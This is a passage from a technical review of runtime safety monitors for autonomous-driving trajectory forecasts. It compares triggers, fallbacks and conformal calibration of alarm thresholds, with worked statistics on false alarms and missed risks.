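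The monitor would also raise no alarm if many of the sampled futures had shown the car driving straight on. That is reasonable, because the planner would then have had the information it needed to wait. A more serious limitation is that the monitor compares predictions with what has already happened, so it can't react until the forecast has started to fail. In this example, the self-driving car is by then already one second into a three-second turn.

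The sampled costs give only an estimate of how unusual the observed cost is. Farid and colleagues call a cost anomalous if it lies in the top share $p$ of the full predicted distribution, and they prove limits on how often sampling leads the monitor to the wrong answer:

$$\text{false alarms} \le \sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}, \qquad \text{missed anomalies} \le \sum_{i=n+1}^{M}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}$$

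With $p = 5\%$ and 59 samples, raising $n$ from 0 to 6 changes the limit on false alarms from 4.8% to 97.3% and the limit on missed anomalies from 95.2% to 2.7%. The two limits always add up to 100%, so only one can be useful at a time. Both concern unusual costs, which aren't necessarily dangerous ones.

For the main test, the team ran its own planner in 260 nuPlan driving scenarios, with Trajectron++ as the predictor. Other road users could react to the car. The team inspected 2,568 forecasts by eye and labelled 3.5% of them as harmful mispredictions. The table gives each trigger's AUROC and its error rates at its best threshold.

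| Trigger | AUROC | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed cost ranked among predicted costs | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Statistical test for rising cost (better of two) | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Time to collision below a limit | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Collision possible if the other driver does the worst | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Observed motion unlikely under the forecast | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

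The last row directly tests the second premise. That trigger responds to the forecast's actual error, measured after the motion has happened, yet it was the worst at finding harmful mispredictions. An uncertainty score has to estimate that error in advance, so it would probably do even worse.

Harmful mispredictions are rare, so even the best trigger produces mostly false alarms. At the rates in the top row, it would catch about 83 of the 90 harmful cases and raise about 208 false alarms. When Farid and colleagues instead set their monitor from the formula, without labelled data, they aimed to miss less than 5% of harmful cases, but it missed 13.9%. The people labelling the forecasts had judged many errors harmful that fell below the top 5% of predicted costs. The best threshold corresponded to roughly the top 35%.

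They also ran the triggers on 3,890 forecasts from collision-free recordings of human driving. The trigger for unlikely motion flagged 58.5% of them, and the cost-based monitor flagged 5.4% or 6.4%, depending on its setting. One scene the monitor flagged resembled the kerb example. The predictor forecast that a pedestrian near a crossing would stand still, but the pedestrian moved quickly towards the car. The worst-case trigger did not flag this scene.

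These experiments only measured detection. The alarms did not change what the vehicle did, so it is unclear how many collisions a fallback would have prevented.

### Checking the scene and the plan together

A planner's confidence is less reliable in unfamiliar scenes. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks both the scene and the plan. One module uses the planner's internal description of each scene to learn which scenes are typical of the training data, and gives unusual scenes a low likelihood. The other estimates whether the planned path will cause a collision or leave the road. Recorded driving contains few collisions, so this module learns from a penalty that increases as a path gets closer to obstacles or the road edge. Both scores also include the planner's confidence in its candidate paths.

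A plan counts as safe only if the scene is familiar and the plan's predicted uncertainty is low. Checking the scene alone is not enough, because one planner hit another vehicle while turning left through dense traffic, a kind of scene that was in its training data. The scene check is still needed because predicted uncertainty can be low even for a type of turn the planner has never seen.

The team tested four learned planners in nuPlan simulations where the vehicle's actions affected the scene and other road users reacted. The average AUROC was 0.82 for unfamiliar scenes, 0.76 for collisions and 0.79 for leaving the road. These are modest results. A threshold that caught 95% of the collisions would also flag 58% of the cases without a collision.

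The combined check caught 90.5% of potentially unsafe scenes, compared with 55.3% and 65.7% for two existing methods. But Wang and colleagues count every unfamiliar scene as potentially unsafe, even if the planner drove through it without a violation. Unfamiliar scenes without a violation account for 10.7 of the 90.5 percentage points. A gate that stopped the car in these scenes might be raising false alarms, which Wang and colleagues would count as successes. The planner may just have been lucky to get through an unfamiliar scene once, but that is a better reason to collect more data on such scenes than to stop the car. The paper also defines unfamiliar scenes as the rarer half of nuPlan's scenario types, and some of these, such as driving through a drop-off area, are common in everyday traffic. Finally, 90.5% is only the share of potentially unsafe scenes caught, so a monitor that flagged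 every scene would score 100%.

### Scoring the planned path instead

A monitor can also estimate how dangerous the planned path is, rather than how good the forecast is. *CATPlan* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict the probability of a collision from an end-to-end planner's internal representations of its planned path and the surrounding vehicles.

On simulated near-crash scenes, this network reached an AUROC of 0.706. A simpler check, which measured how close the planned path came to the planner's own forecasts for other vehicles, reached 0.494, no better than guessing. On real recordings from nuScenes, the network reached 0.80 with one planner and 0.92 with another. When it caught half the paths that came too close to another road user, 31% to 46% of its alarms were correct.

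The network also missed a bus directly ahead because the perception system had not detected it, so there was no representation of the bus for the network to read. The near-crash scenes came from a closed-loop simulator, where the vehicle's actions change what happens next, but the collision score triggered no response in these tests.

Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) make the general case for this kind of trigger in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*. They argue that novelty and uncertainty only approximate risk, and that using them often means assuming a network is always reliable in some situations and always unreliable in others. Scoring each planned path avoids this assumption and accounts for paths that are safe in a strange scene or dangerous in an ordinary one.

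One monitor simulates the car's motion along the path planned by a neural network. It adds up the risk from nearby road users, lane markings, junctions where the car doesn't have right of way, and areas off the road. If the highest risk along the path exceeds 0.7, a model predictive control (MPC) planner takes over.

A risk score also needs a forecast. The paper's forecast assumes that pedestrians keep their present velocity and that vehicles keep their speed and steering angle. In the left-turn example, it correctly predicts that the oncoming car will drive straight on, but it fails for the tractor that swings right before turning left. A pedestrian standing at the kerb has a velocity of zero, so the forecast keeps them there. The paper's risk zones extend further around pedestrians than around cars, which helps, but this amounts to a fixed allowance for uncertainty.

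The risk score also depends on perception. In the experiments, the simulator supplied exact speeds, lane positions and map data, which a real car would have to estimate. Uncertainty alone is a poor trigger, as Janssen and colleagues argue, but a risk score still has to allow for errors in its inputs, and an uncertainty estimate can indicate how large that allowance should be.

### Hard switches

Janssen and colleagues use a hard switch, so one planner or the other always has full control. They tested it in 160 closed-loop simulated scenarios where a car or ambulance ran a red light. Collisions with the other vehicle fell from 48 to 5.

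In seven scenarios, however, the car hit trees or fences beside the road, which never happened without the switch. All seven were at the same junction, where the MPC planner tried to steer away from the other vehicle more sharply than the car could manage. A newer version of the neural network, without the switch, hit the other vehicle in eight scenarios and had no other collisions. A better network could therefore have achieved most of the improvement without the roadside collisions. The system also ran slower than real time.

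A hard switch reacts very differently to almost identical scores. With a threshold of 0.7, the car follows the network at 0.69 and the MPC planner at 0.71. This does little harm if the fallback is minor, such as waiting another two seconds behind the line before a left turn. But in the middle of a manoeuvre, a small change in the score can cause a sudden change of path.

### Widening the forecast after errors

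A gentler response is to keep using the forecast but allow for larger errors. *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2025) turns each forecast into a region that the other vehicle should stay inside, and flags any plan that enters it. Conformal prediction sets the region's initial size. While driving, the system compares past forecasts with what happened and updates its confidence in the predictor. In one version, the region grows as confidence falls.

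Two other versions respond in tiers. If confidence drops below 0.75, they replace the forecast region with a more cautious one. In one version, the new region covers everywhere the other vehicle could go using any steering and acceleration that the predictor considers plausible. The second version allows any steering and acceleration within fixed physical limits.

The team trained a predictor on recordings from Singapore and tested it there and in Boston. The recordings contained no dangerous driving, so the team created unsafe plans by altering the car's path so that it reached a crossing point at the same time as another vehicle.

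| Region used to check the plan | Missed, Singapore | False alarms, Singapore | Missed, Boston | False alarms, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's own 99% region | 33.3% | 1.2% | 51.9% | 1.2% |
| Conformal region | 3.0% | 8.6% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| Conformal region that grows | 0% | 15.6% | 7.4% | 9.2% |
| Switch to plausible controls | 0% | 13.4% | 3.7% | 9.9% |
| Switch to physical limits | 0% | 24.4% | 0% | 21.2% |
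| Physical limits throughout | 0% | 43.7% | 0% | 45.4% |

Using the physical limits only when confidence was low caught every unsafe plan and caused about half as many false alarms as using them all the time. The growing region missed some unsafe plans in Boston but caused fewer than half as many false alarms as switching to the physical limits. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 33 unsafe cases in Singapore and 54 in Boston, so a difference of a few points may reflect only one or two cases. Growing the region took about one extra millisecond, while the version with plausible controls needed 0.21 seconds per check. All these tests used recorded traffic rather than a vehicle running the monitor.

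A planner can also keep clear of such regions, so that more uncertainty means a wider safety margin. This solves much of the problem with the departing car and the pedestrian, where uncertainty alone was a poor trigger, because the planner compares the uncertainty with its own path. The wide region around the departing car covers road that the self-driving car won't reach during the plan, so its plan doesn't change. Widening the pedestrian's region by a metre extends it into the lane, so the self-driving car slows down or moves over.

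The drawback of wider margins is extra caution. In the pedestrian tests by Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues, recalibrated ellipses nearly always lengthened the robot's path. Margins also can't help if the forecast is wrong but has low predicted uncertainty, and the region doesn't grow in time. In the earlier example, all five models wrongly predicted that the oncoming car would brake, and even tripling the margin would have made no difference.

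### Mixing learned and rule-based forecasts

*Multi-Predictor Fusion* (Veer, Sharma and Pavone, 2023) combines a learned predictor with a rule-based one. The rule-based predictor assumes that drivers avoid collisions, follow the nearest lane and keep to the speed limit, with the more important rules taking priority. The system draws a share $b$ of its sampled paths from the learned predictor and the remaining $1-b$ from the rule-based one.

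After each time step, the system updates the weight according to how well each predictor did:

$$b_{\text{new}} = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\alpha^{\eta}}{1+\alpha^{\eta}} + \gamma b_0, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\Gamma_l\, b}{\Gamma_r\,(1-b)}$$

Here $\Gamma_l$ and $\Gamma_r$ measure how well the learned and rule-based forecasts fitted the latest observation, and $b_0$ is the starting weight of 0.5. The paper sets both $\eta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.1, so the changes are small. If the rule-based forecast fits ten times better, the learned predictor's weight falls from 0.50 to about 0.45, and it supplies 9 of the 20 sampled paths instead of 10.

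On nuPlan recordings with a four-second horizon, the average displacement error was 2.38 metres for the learned predictor, 1.66 for the rule-based one and 1.95 for the mixture. The mixture had the lowest error for the best of 20 paths, at 0.54 metres compared with 0.87 and 0.96 for the other two. It also had the lowest average error in the worst tenth of cases.

Veer and colleagues compared this with a hard switch that used the rule-based predictor whenever the learned one fitted recent observations poorly. On nuPlan, the mixture had lower errors than the hard switch, whose average error was about 2.27 metres and best-of-20 error about 0.77. On the Lyft dataset, the mixture again had lower average errors, but in the worst tenth of cases its error was 6.63 metres, compared with 6.23 for the hard switch at its lowest threshold. At that threshold, the hard switch must rarely have used the rule-based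 predictor, because its results were almost identical to those of the learned predictor alone.

The mixture's weights didn't vary much either. The rule-based predictor's weight averaged 0.53 or 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.06 or less. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from always including both kinds of forecast, rather than from reacting when one of them failed.

That could still prevent harmful mispredictions. A rule-based predictor might assume that the vessel approaching the cargo ship from starboard will hold its course. About half the sampled futures would then contain a conflict, even if the learned predictor was sure the vessel would turn off towards the harbour. The cargo ship could give way early without any alarm, but it would also give way to all the vessels that do turn off. The paper tested only forecast accuracy on recorded road traffic and left closed-loop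 driving to future work.

### Repairing the plan

Instead of replacing the planner, a monitor can block one manoeuvre or correct it. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Gating Before Commitment*, studied this with a small language model that reads a text description of the traffic. It labels another vehicle's behaviour as yielding, blocking, merging, passing or uncertain. A fixed table then gives a disagreement value $d$ between 0 and 1, depending on how well the label fits the motion forecast and the car's own manoeuvre. With $c$ for the model's confidence in its label, the score is

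$$s = (1-c) + d$$

The system smooths this score over planning cycles. If the score gets too high, the system blocks sideways corrections and guides the planned path back towards the middle of the lane.

The main test used a video of a real accident in which a car let an oncoming pickup pass, then steered across the centre line, left the road and rolled over. Xu and Sankar didn't have the car's original planner, so they used a substitute that reproduced the departure. The gate acted 72 milliseconds after the drift began and 161 milliseconds before the car would have left its corridor. The repaired plan stayed in the corridor in all ten replays, but the decisions were the same each time, so the ten replays count as one success. In four other crash clips, the car was already at the edge of the corridor when the gate acted, and the repair never kept it inside. The surrounding traffic stayed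 as recorded in every replay.

The first version also raised nine false alarms in 5.9 minutes of ordinary driving, all because the scoring table treated the label "uncertain" as half a conflict. In the second version, an uncertain label added no disagreement and could not trigger a repair by itself. After this change and a new threshold, the rate fell from 1.54 to 0.34 false alarms per minute. In one crash clip, the first version had raised an alarm just before the drift began, while the second raised it 1.1 seconds after the drift began. According to the logs, the earlier alarm had come from the same scoring mistake.

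This evidence applies only to gates that use the monitor's uncertainty. If the monitor can't predict what another driver will do, that isn't evidence that the car's plan is bad. Uncertainty in the planner's own forecast may be a reason to doubt the plan if the plan depends on that forecast. However, a gate that ignores the monitor's uncertainty can't start a repair in situations its model doesn't capture.

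The language model added little when the warning sign was in the other vehicle's motion. On nuScenes, at the same 9.3% false-alarm rate, a simple geometric rule detected 80.0% of conflicts and the full system detected 23.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the geometric rule, because the conflict labels also came from a rule about vehicle motion.

### Updating the planner while driving

*Centaur* instead changes the planner itself when the planner is uncertain. The planner scores thousands of possible paths. *Centaur* groups a sample of these into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and converts each group's total score into a probability. The uncertainty score is the entropy of these five probabilities, which is high when several directions score well.

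The system then calculates how small changes to the network's weights would lower this entropy, averages the result over up to four recent frames, and updates the weights once before planning the next path. In a roundabout where the original planner chose a leftward path into oncoming traffic, the updated planner chose a slight right turn and avoided a collision.

Updating the planner raised the overall score from 90.3 to 92.6 and hardly changed the progress score. On the same benchmark, the fallback lowered the overall score to between 63.1 and 65.9. The benchmark scores a four-second plan against recorded traffic, so it does not show what happens when other drivers respond to the updated planner, or when many updates follow one another on a long drive.

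Using low uncertainty as the training goal can also reinforce mistakes. The update makes the planner favour one direction more strongly but adds no information about whether that direction is safe. If most of the high-scoring paths lead the wrong way, the planner becomes more confident in the mistake and its uncertainty score falls. A gate that uses this score then becomes less likely to trigger the fallback.

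## Setting the threshold between false alarms and missed risks

Each of these triggers needs a threshold. With a lower threshold, the vehicle catches more harmful mispredictions but also slows down unnecessarily more often. The best setting depends on how rare harmful mispredictions are and how serious the fallback's drawbacks are, including the danger it creates.

### Detection, false alarms and precision

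Each time the gate decides, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Gate switches to fallback | Gate relies on forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Relying would do harm | Catch | Missed risk |
| Relying would be safe | False alarm | Correct reliance |

Three ratios summarise how often each outcome occurs:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{catches}}{\text{catches} + \text{missed risks}}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms} + \text{correct reliance}}$$

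$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{catches}}{\text{catches} + \text{false alarms}}$$

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that do, so neither depends on how common harmful cases are. Precision, the share of alarms that are justified, does depend on how common they are.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. At the highest threshold, the gate never switches and both rates are 0%. As the threshold falls, both rise until the gate always switches and both are 100%. A score no better than chance gives a diagonal line, while a good score gives a curve that climbs steeply at the start. The AUROC is the area under this curve. It gives equal weight to false-alarm rates of 1% and 60%, although no one would deploy a gate with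 a 60% false-alarm rate. Two gates with the same AUROC can therefore have very different detection rates at the low false-alarm rates that are acceptable in practice.

### When switching is worth it

Let $p$ be the chance of harm if the vehicle relies on the forecast, and $q$ the chance of equally serious harm if it uses the fallback. Let $L$ be the loss from that harm and $c$ the ordinary cost of the fallback, such as delay. Relying on the forecast has an expected loss of $pL$, and the fallback has an expected loss of $qL + c$. Switching is worthwhile when $pL > qL + c$, which is the same as

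$$p > q + \frac{c}{L}$$

The numbers in this left-turn example are invented. Before the car moves off, its fallback is to wait behind the line. If waiting has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a crash, and a crash is as bad as a million such delays, the car should wait when the chance of harm from turning exceeds 11 in a million. Two seconds into the turn, the car is halfway across the oncoming lane, and its fallback is to stop there. If stopping has a 20% chance of causing a crash, the car should keep going unless the chance of harm from continuing exceeds 20%.

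The threshold should therefore be higher when the fallback is risky, because switching replaces one danger with another. If $q$ is greater than $p$, switching makes a crash more likely, even when the delay does no harm. A fixed threshold can't be right both before the turn and during it.

A low-speed bump from behind is usually less serious than a side impact, so the two may need different values of $L$. Developers also have to convert the uncertainty score, such as the entropy of a forecast or the variance of an ensemble, into a probability of harm $p$. To do this, they measure how often relying on the forecast would have done harm at each level of the score, which takes a lot of labelled data when harm is rare.

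There is evidence that $q$ isn't zero. In the tests by Janssen and colleagues, the fallback planner caused seven roadside collisions that didn't happen without it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analysed 30 failed driving episodes with simulated faults. The fallback had started in all 30 but didn't prevent the mission from failing, and 24 involved a safety failure of the vehicle. Because the analysis covered only failed episodes, it doesn't show how often the fallback worked.

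### Why most alarms are false

In an illustrative example, a vehicle makes one million decisions, and relying on the forecast would do harm in 100 of them. Its gate detects 95% of the harmful cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying would do harm | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Relying would be safe | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the gate's 10,094 alarms are justified, a precision of 0.94%. The gate is fairly accurate, but safe cases are so common that 1% of them far outnumber all the harmful ones.

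A false-alarm rate of 1% at 95% detection is optimistic. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 anomaly detectors on six simulated control tasks and games. The lowest false-alarm rate at 95% detection was 12.8%. None of the tasks involved road vehicles, but that rate would produce about 128,000 false alarms in the example above, or more than 1,300 for every correct detection.

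A gate with low precision can still be useful. Without the gate, there are 100 harmful outcomes per million decisions. With it, there are 5 from missed risks, plus $10{,}094\,q$ from the fallback, where $q$ is the probability that one use of the fallback does harm. If the fallback does harm once in 1,000 uses, the total is about 15. If it does harm once in 100 uses, the total is about 106, which is worse than having no gate. The gate breaks even when $q$ is 0.94%, the same as the precision, as the cost rule implies when delay carries no penalty.

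That calculation treats all alarms alike, but the last ones added are the least useful. Suppose a higher threshold gives 90% detection and 0.5% false alarms. Lowering it to reach 95% detection and 1% false alarms adds 5 catches and about 5,000 false alarms, so only one in 1,000 of the extra alarms is justified. If the fallback does harm once in 500 uses, the gate would still be worthwhile overall, but it would be better with the higher threshold.

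The ROC curve shows where to stop. With $\pi$ for the share of decisions in which relying would do harm, each catch saves $(1-q)L - c$ on average and each false alarm costs $qL + c$. Lowering the threshold pays for as long as the slope of the curve is greater than

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{qL + c}{(1-q)L - c}$$

With $\pi$ at 1 in 10,000, $q$ at 1 in 1,000 and a negligible $c$, the required slope is about 10. Each additional percentage point of false alarms must then add at least ten percentage points of detection, which happens only on the steep initial part of a ROC curve.

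### What false alarms cost

Sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash. Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes hard for no visible reason. The driver behind is one second back, a gap of 15 metres, and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake equally hard, the car behind needs an extra 22.5 metres to stop, so it hits the car in front. At a two-second gap, it would stop with 7.5 metres to spare. Waiting behind the line before a left turn is much less likely to cause such a crash, but it blocks the drivers behind, and some of them may try to get past.

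Frequent false alarms can also lead people to dismiss alarms. In the illustrative example, a remote operator who had to respond to every alarm would deal with about 106 false alarms for each justified one, and would have good reason to start dismissing them. Engineers can lose patience with false alarms too, and Uber built a delay into its test cars' emergency response to avoid them. Engineers also measure the mean time to a false alarm, because the rate per decision can make the problem look smaller than it is. At ten decisions a second, a 1% rate means an average of one false alarm every ten seconds, although they would tend to come in clusters.

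Studies of monitors usually measure lost performance rather than these effects. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three measures in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. *Safety gain* is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it. *Residual hazard* is the danger that remains compared with a perfect model, and *availability cost* is how much of its task the system fails to do because of the monitor. Safety gain can be negative, so it can account for alarms that do harm. Many evaluations exclude this possibility by assuming that a false alarm only reduces availability.

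*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied these measures to a network that helps an aircraft land by camera. The network made errors on about 20% of the images. Three monitors together rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3. Each added monitor caught errors that the others missed but also made the system less available. Neither this test nor the ones described below involved a driver following behind or an operator who could lose trust in the system, so the effect of false alarms on such people remains largely a matter of judgement.

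### Conformal calibration

The cost rule requires a probability of harm, which is hard to estimate. Conformal prediction offers a simpler option. The developers choose the largest share of harmful cases they are willing to miss, and the method sets a threshold that keeps to it. It works as follows:

1. Fix the predictor and the score, with higher scores meaning more danger.
2. Run them on cases that played no part in training, and keep only those in which relying on the forecast would have done harm.
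3. Compute the score for each of these harmful cases and sort the scores.
4. Set the threshold at the lowest score.
5. In operation, raise an alarm whenever the score is at or above the threshold.

Suppose the gate raises an alarm whenever a case scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring of 19 harmful examples. It then misses a new harmful case only if that case scores lower than all 19. Assume the new case is *exchangeable* with the examples, meaning that the order of the 20 cases gives no clue to which one is new. If there are no ties, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the probability of a miss is 1 in 20, or 5%. Ties can only reduce this probability, because a new case that ties with the lowest-scoring example triggers an alarm.

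More generally, with $N$ harmful examples and a threshold at the $k$-th lowest score,

$$\text{chance of missing a new harmful case} \le \frac{k}{N+1}$$

With 99 examples, setting the threshold at the fifth-lowest score also gives 5%, and the threshold no longer depends on a single odd example. The 5% figure holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how accurate the predictor is.

Even 19 harmful examples may be hard to find. At the illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000, collecting them would take an average of 190,000 labelled decisions. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, generated unsafe examples in simulation instead. Their alarm warns a test pilot 0.25 seconds before an aircraft's sideways acceleration becomes too high. They calibrated it on 50 unsafe runs with randomly varied aircraft properties and tested it on 500 more.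 Across ten calibration sets, the average miss rate stayed below the target. The test runs came from the same simulator, however, so the result doesn't show that simulated failures resemble real ones closely enough to calibrate an alarm for real flights.

### Tests on driving and grasping

The method comes from Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, who designed it for warning systems with few examples of danger. They also proved how badly such a system must perform if it has too few. Any warning rule that uses only the order of the scores of $T$ harmful examples and a new case, and guarantees a miss rate of at most $\varepsilon$, has a false-alarm rate of at least

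$$1 - (1+T)\,\varepsilon$$

With a 5% target and 9 examples, at least half of all safe cases would trigger a false alarm. With 19 or more examples, the formula no longer forces any false alarms. Luo and colleagues recommend about 30 examples for this target, to leave some margin.

They mainly tested a system that warns a human driver. It used Trajectron++ as the predictor, and they counted a situation as unsafe if another road user came too close, with greater weight given to those in the car's direction of travel. They used 952 scenes from nuScenes and about 16,000 from Lyft, and took only one path from each scene because paths from the same scene are correlated. They calibrated the system on 50 to 70 unsafe examples for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft.

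The miss rate, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, always stayed within the guaranteed limit. On nuScenes, the false-alarm rate was well below 1%, much lower than the 8.4% that Farid and colleagues reported for their cost-based monitor. However, the tasks were different. Luo and colleagues counted any close approach as unsafe, even if the predictor had forecast it correctly, whereas Farid and colleagues looked for harmful errors in the forecast. Many of the safe cases in the warning test were probably also easy, with nobody nearby.

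Another test used a robot arm, with the network's predicted chance of a successful grasp as the score. Tightening the miss target from 10% to 5% raised the false-alarm rate from 4% to 11%. When Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the guarantee, but the system raised an alarm in 90% to 95% of safe cases. Conformal calibration can make any score meet a limit on misses, but with a bad score the system meets it by raising an alarm nearly all the time.

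The threshold depends only on harmful examples, so developers can deliberately collect extra near-crashes without weakening the guarantee, as long as they are the kinds the vehicle will meet. When Luo and colleagues deleted safe examples from the calibration data, the results changed little.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 examples the developers might have collected. Once they have collected one set, the threshold is fixed, and its true miss rate may be higher or lower. The chance that the true rate is above $x$ is $(1-x)^{19}$. About 38% of teams following the recipe would therefore end up with a miss rate above 5%, and about 14% with one above 10%.

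On the Lyft data, with a setting of 6%, the miss rate had a variance of 0.0014 across the 100 splits, which Luo and colleagues describe as very low. But that is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so miss rates of about 10% would not be unusual, although part of the spread comes from the small number of unsafe cases in each test set.

Developers who want more certainty about their own threshold need more data. To be 95% sure that the true miss rate is at most 5%, they need 59 examples instead of 19 if they still set the threshold at the lowest score. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses a more general correction for a fixed set of $N$ examples. It raises the required quantile by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2N)}$, where $\beta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. This correction is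 more conservative, so developers would need about 600 examples for the same target.

The guarantee also averages over situations. Suppose nine in ten harmful cases happen in daylight and the gate misses 2% of them. It could then miss 32% of the cases at night and still miss only 5% overall. A passenger who travels only at night would benefit little from that average. Misses can also cluster in time. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters more to a company with a large fleet than to an individual driver, because many of the company's vehicles could fail in the same conditions.

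The test with random numbers showed that there is no limit on false alarms either. Developers can set one by calibrating on safe cases instead. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. It calibrates on successful runs and limits the share of new successful runs that trigger any alarm, but it does not limit misses. If the score separates harmful and safe cases poorly, no threshold will satisfy both limits.

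The guarantee can fail when conditions change. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested a monitor that looks at a camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, supplies information used to estimate whether the path will lead to a collision within 2.5 seconds. They calibrated the monitor on some simulated scenarios and tested it on others of the same three types: a car braking hard, pedestrians on the road, and a wall.

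With a conformal threshold meant to catch 90% of collisions, the monitor caught 77.5% using one vision-language model and 80.5% using another. The miss rate was about twice the target, even though the new scenarios were similar to the old ones. Frames from the same drive also resemble one another, which breaks the exchangeability assumption in a second way. The study's 40,455 frames came from only 90 simulated drives, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent frames would.

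### Separate thresholds for separate scenarios

Developers can calibrate each kind of situation separately instead of averaging over all of them, but they can't extend this to individual cases. *CHOIR* (2026), a study of injury severity in road crashes, cites proofs that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every possible input unless its prediction sets are uselessly large. Developers therefore have to define a limited number of groups in advance.

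*Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* divides nuPlan recordings into four groups and calibrates forecast regions for each. The table shows the results for a target of 90% over an eight-second horizon, and how much of each forecast the method classifies as usable. The group the paper calls roundabouts consists of pick-up and drop-off areas.

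| Scenario | Coverage at 90% target | Average region | Usable forecast, 80% target | Usable forecast, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 m² | 3.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Pick-up and drop-off | 92.8% | 118 m² | 2.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 m² | 0.8 s | 0.5 s |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 m² | 1.1 s | 0.7 s |

The regions at intersections are about seven times as large as in normal driving, so one shared region would be far too large for one group or too small for the other. But a region of 691 square metres covers as much area as nearly 200 metres of traffic lane, and a planner that had to keep out of it could hardly use the intersection. The left turn in the road example takes three seconds, much longer than an intersection forecast stays usable at either target, so a gate that followed these limits would keep the car waiting for nearly all oncoming traffic.

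The coverage figures are also generous, because the predictor outputs several paths and a forecast counts as correct if the road user stays within the region around any one of them. A moving vehicle has no way to identify that path in advance. The limit on the usable forecast also depends on a risk formula whose settings the developers chose.

Setting separate thresholds requires separate data from each group. If each group needs 19 harmful examples, four groups need 76, and dividing each group into day and night doubles that. The vehicle must also recognise which group it is in. This is easy for an intersection on the map but harder for a lane change, which another driver may not yet have started.

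Marques and colleagues avoid fixed groups by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the present scene. This brought detection close to the 90% target, at 89.6% with one vision-language model and 88.4% with the other, but the false-alarm rate rose from 27.7% to 51.8% with the first model and from 30.4% to 44.5% with the second. A gate that triggers in about half of safe cases isn't practical if the fallback is to stop. It might still be useful for a mild response, such as easing off the accelerator.

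### Thresholds that adapt while driving

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with changing conditions by adjusting the calibration after every observation. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the miss rate that the system uses to size its region at step $t$. A smaller $\alpha_t$ produces a larger region. The system then updates it with

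$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the true value fell outside the region and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of 10% and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. The two changes balance when there are nine successes for every miss, which is exactly the target.

This works even if conditions change in ways that nobody expected. After $T$ steps, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

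$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed setting failed to cover the actual volatility of shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive intervals kept coverage close to 90%.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data. With the settings above, the formula limits the gap between the miss rate and the target to $181/T$, so guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point takes 18,100 forecasts. That is half an hour of driving at ten forecasts a second, or 25 days for a ship that updates its forecast every two minutes.

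The average also allows many misses in a row. Starting from 10%, the formula can allow 23 consecutive misses before it forces the region to cover everything. That would be 2.3 seconds for the car and 46 minutes for the ship, long enough for the crossing vessel to have passed or hit the ship. Such a long run is unlikely because the region normally grows after each miss. A larger step size shortens the longest possible run but makes the region grow and shrink more abruptly.

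Long forecasts can be checked only after a delay. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses the method to help a drone avoid a flying frisbee. A forecast of the frisbee's position six steps ahead can be checked only six steps later, so the planner always adjusts its prediction regions for long forecasts using old errors. In the left turn, the car can check its three-second forecast only as it finishes crossing. The paper's guarantee covers only forecasts one step ahead.

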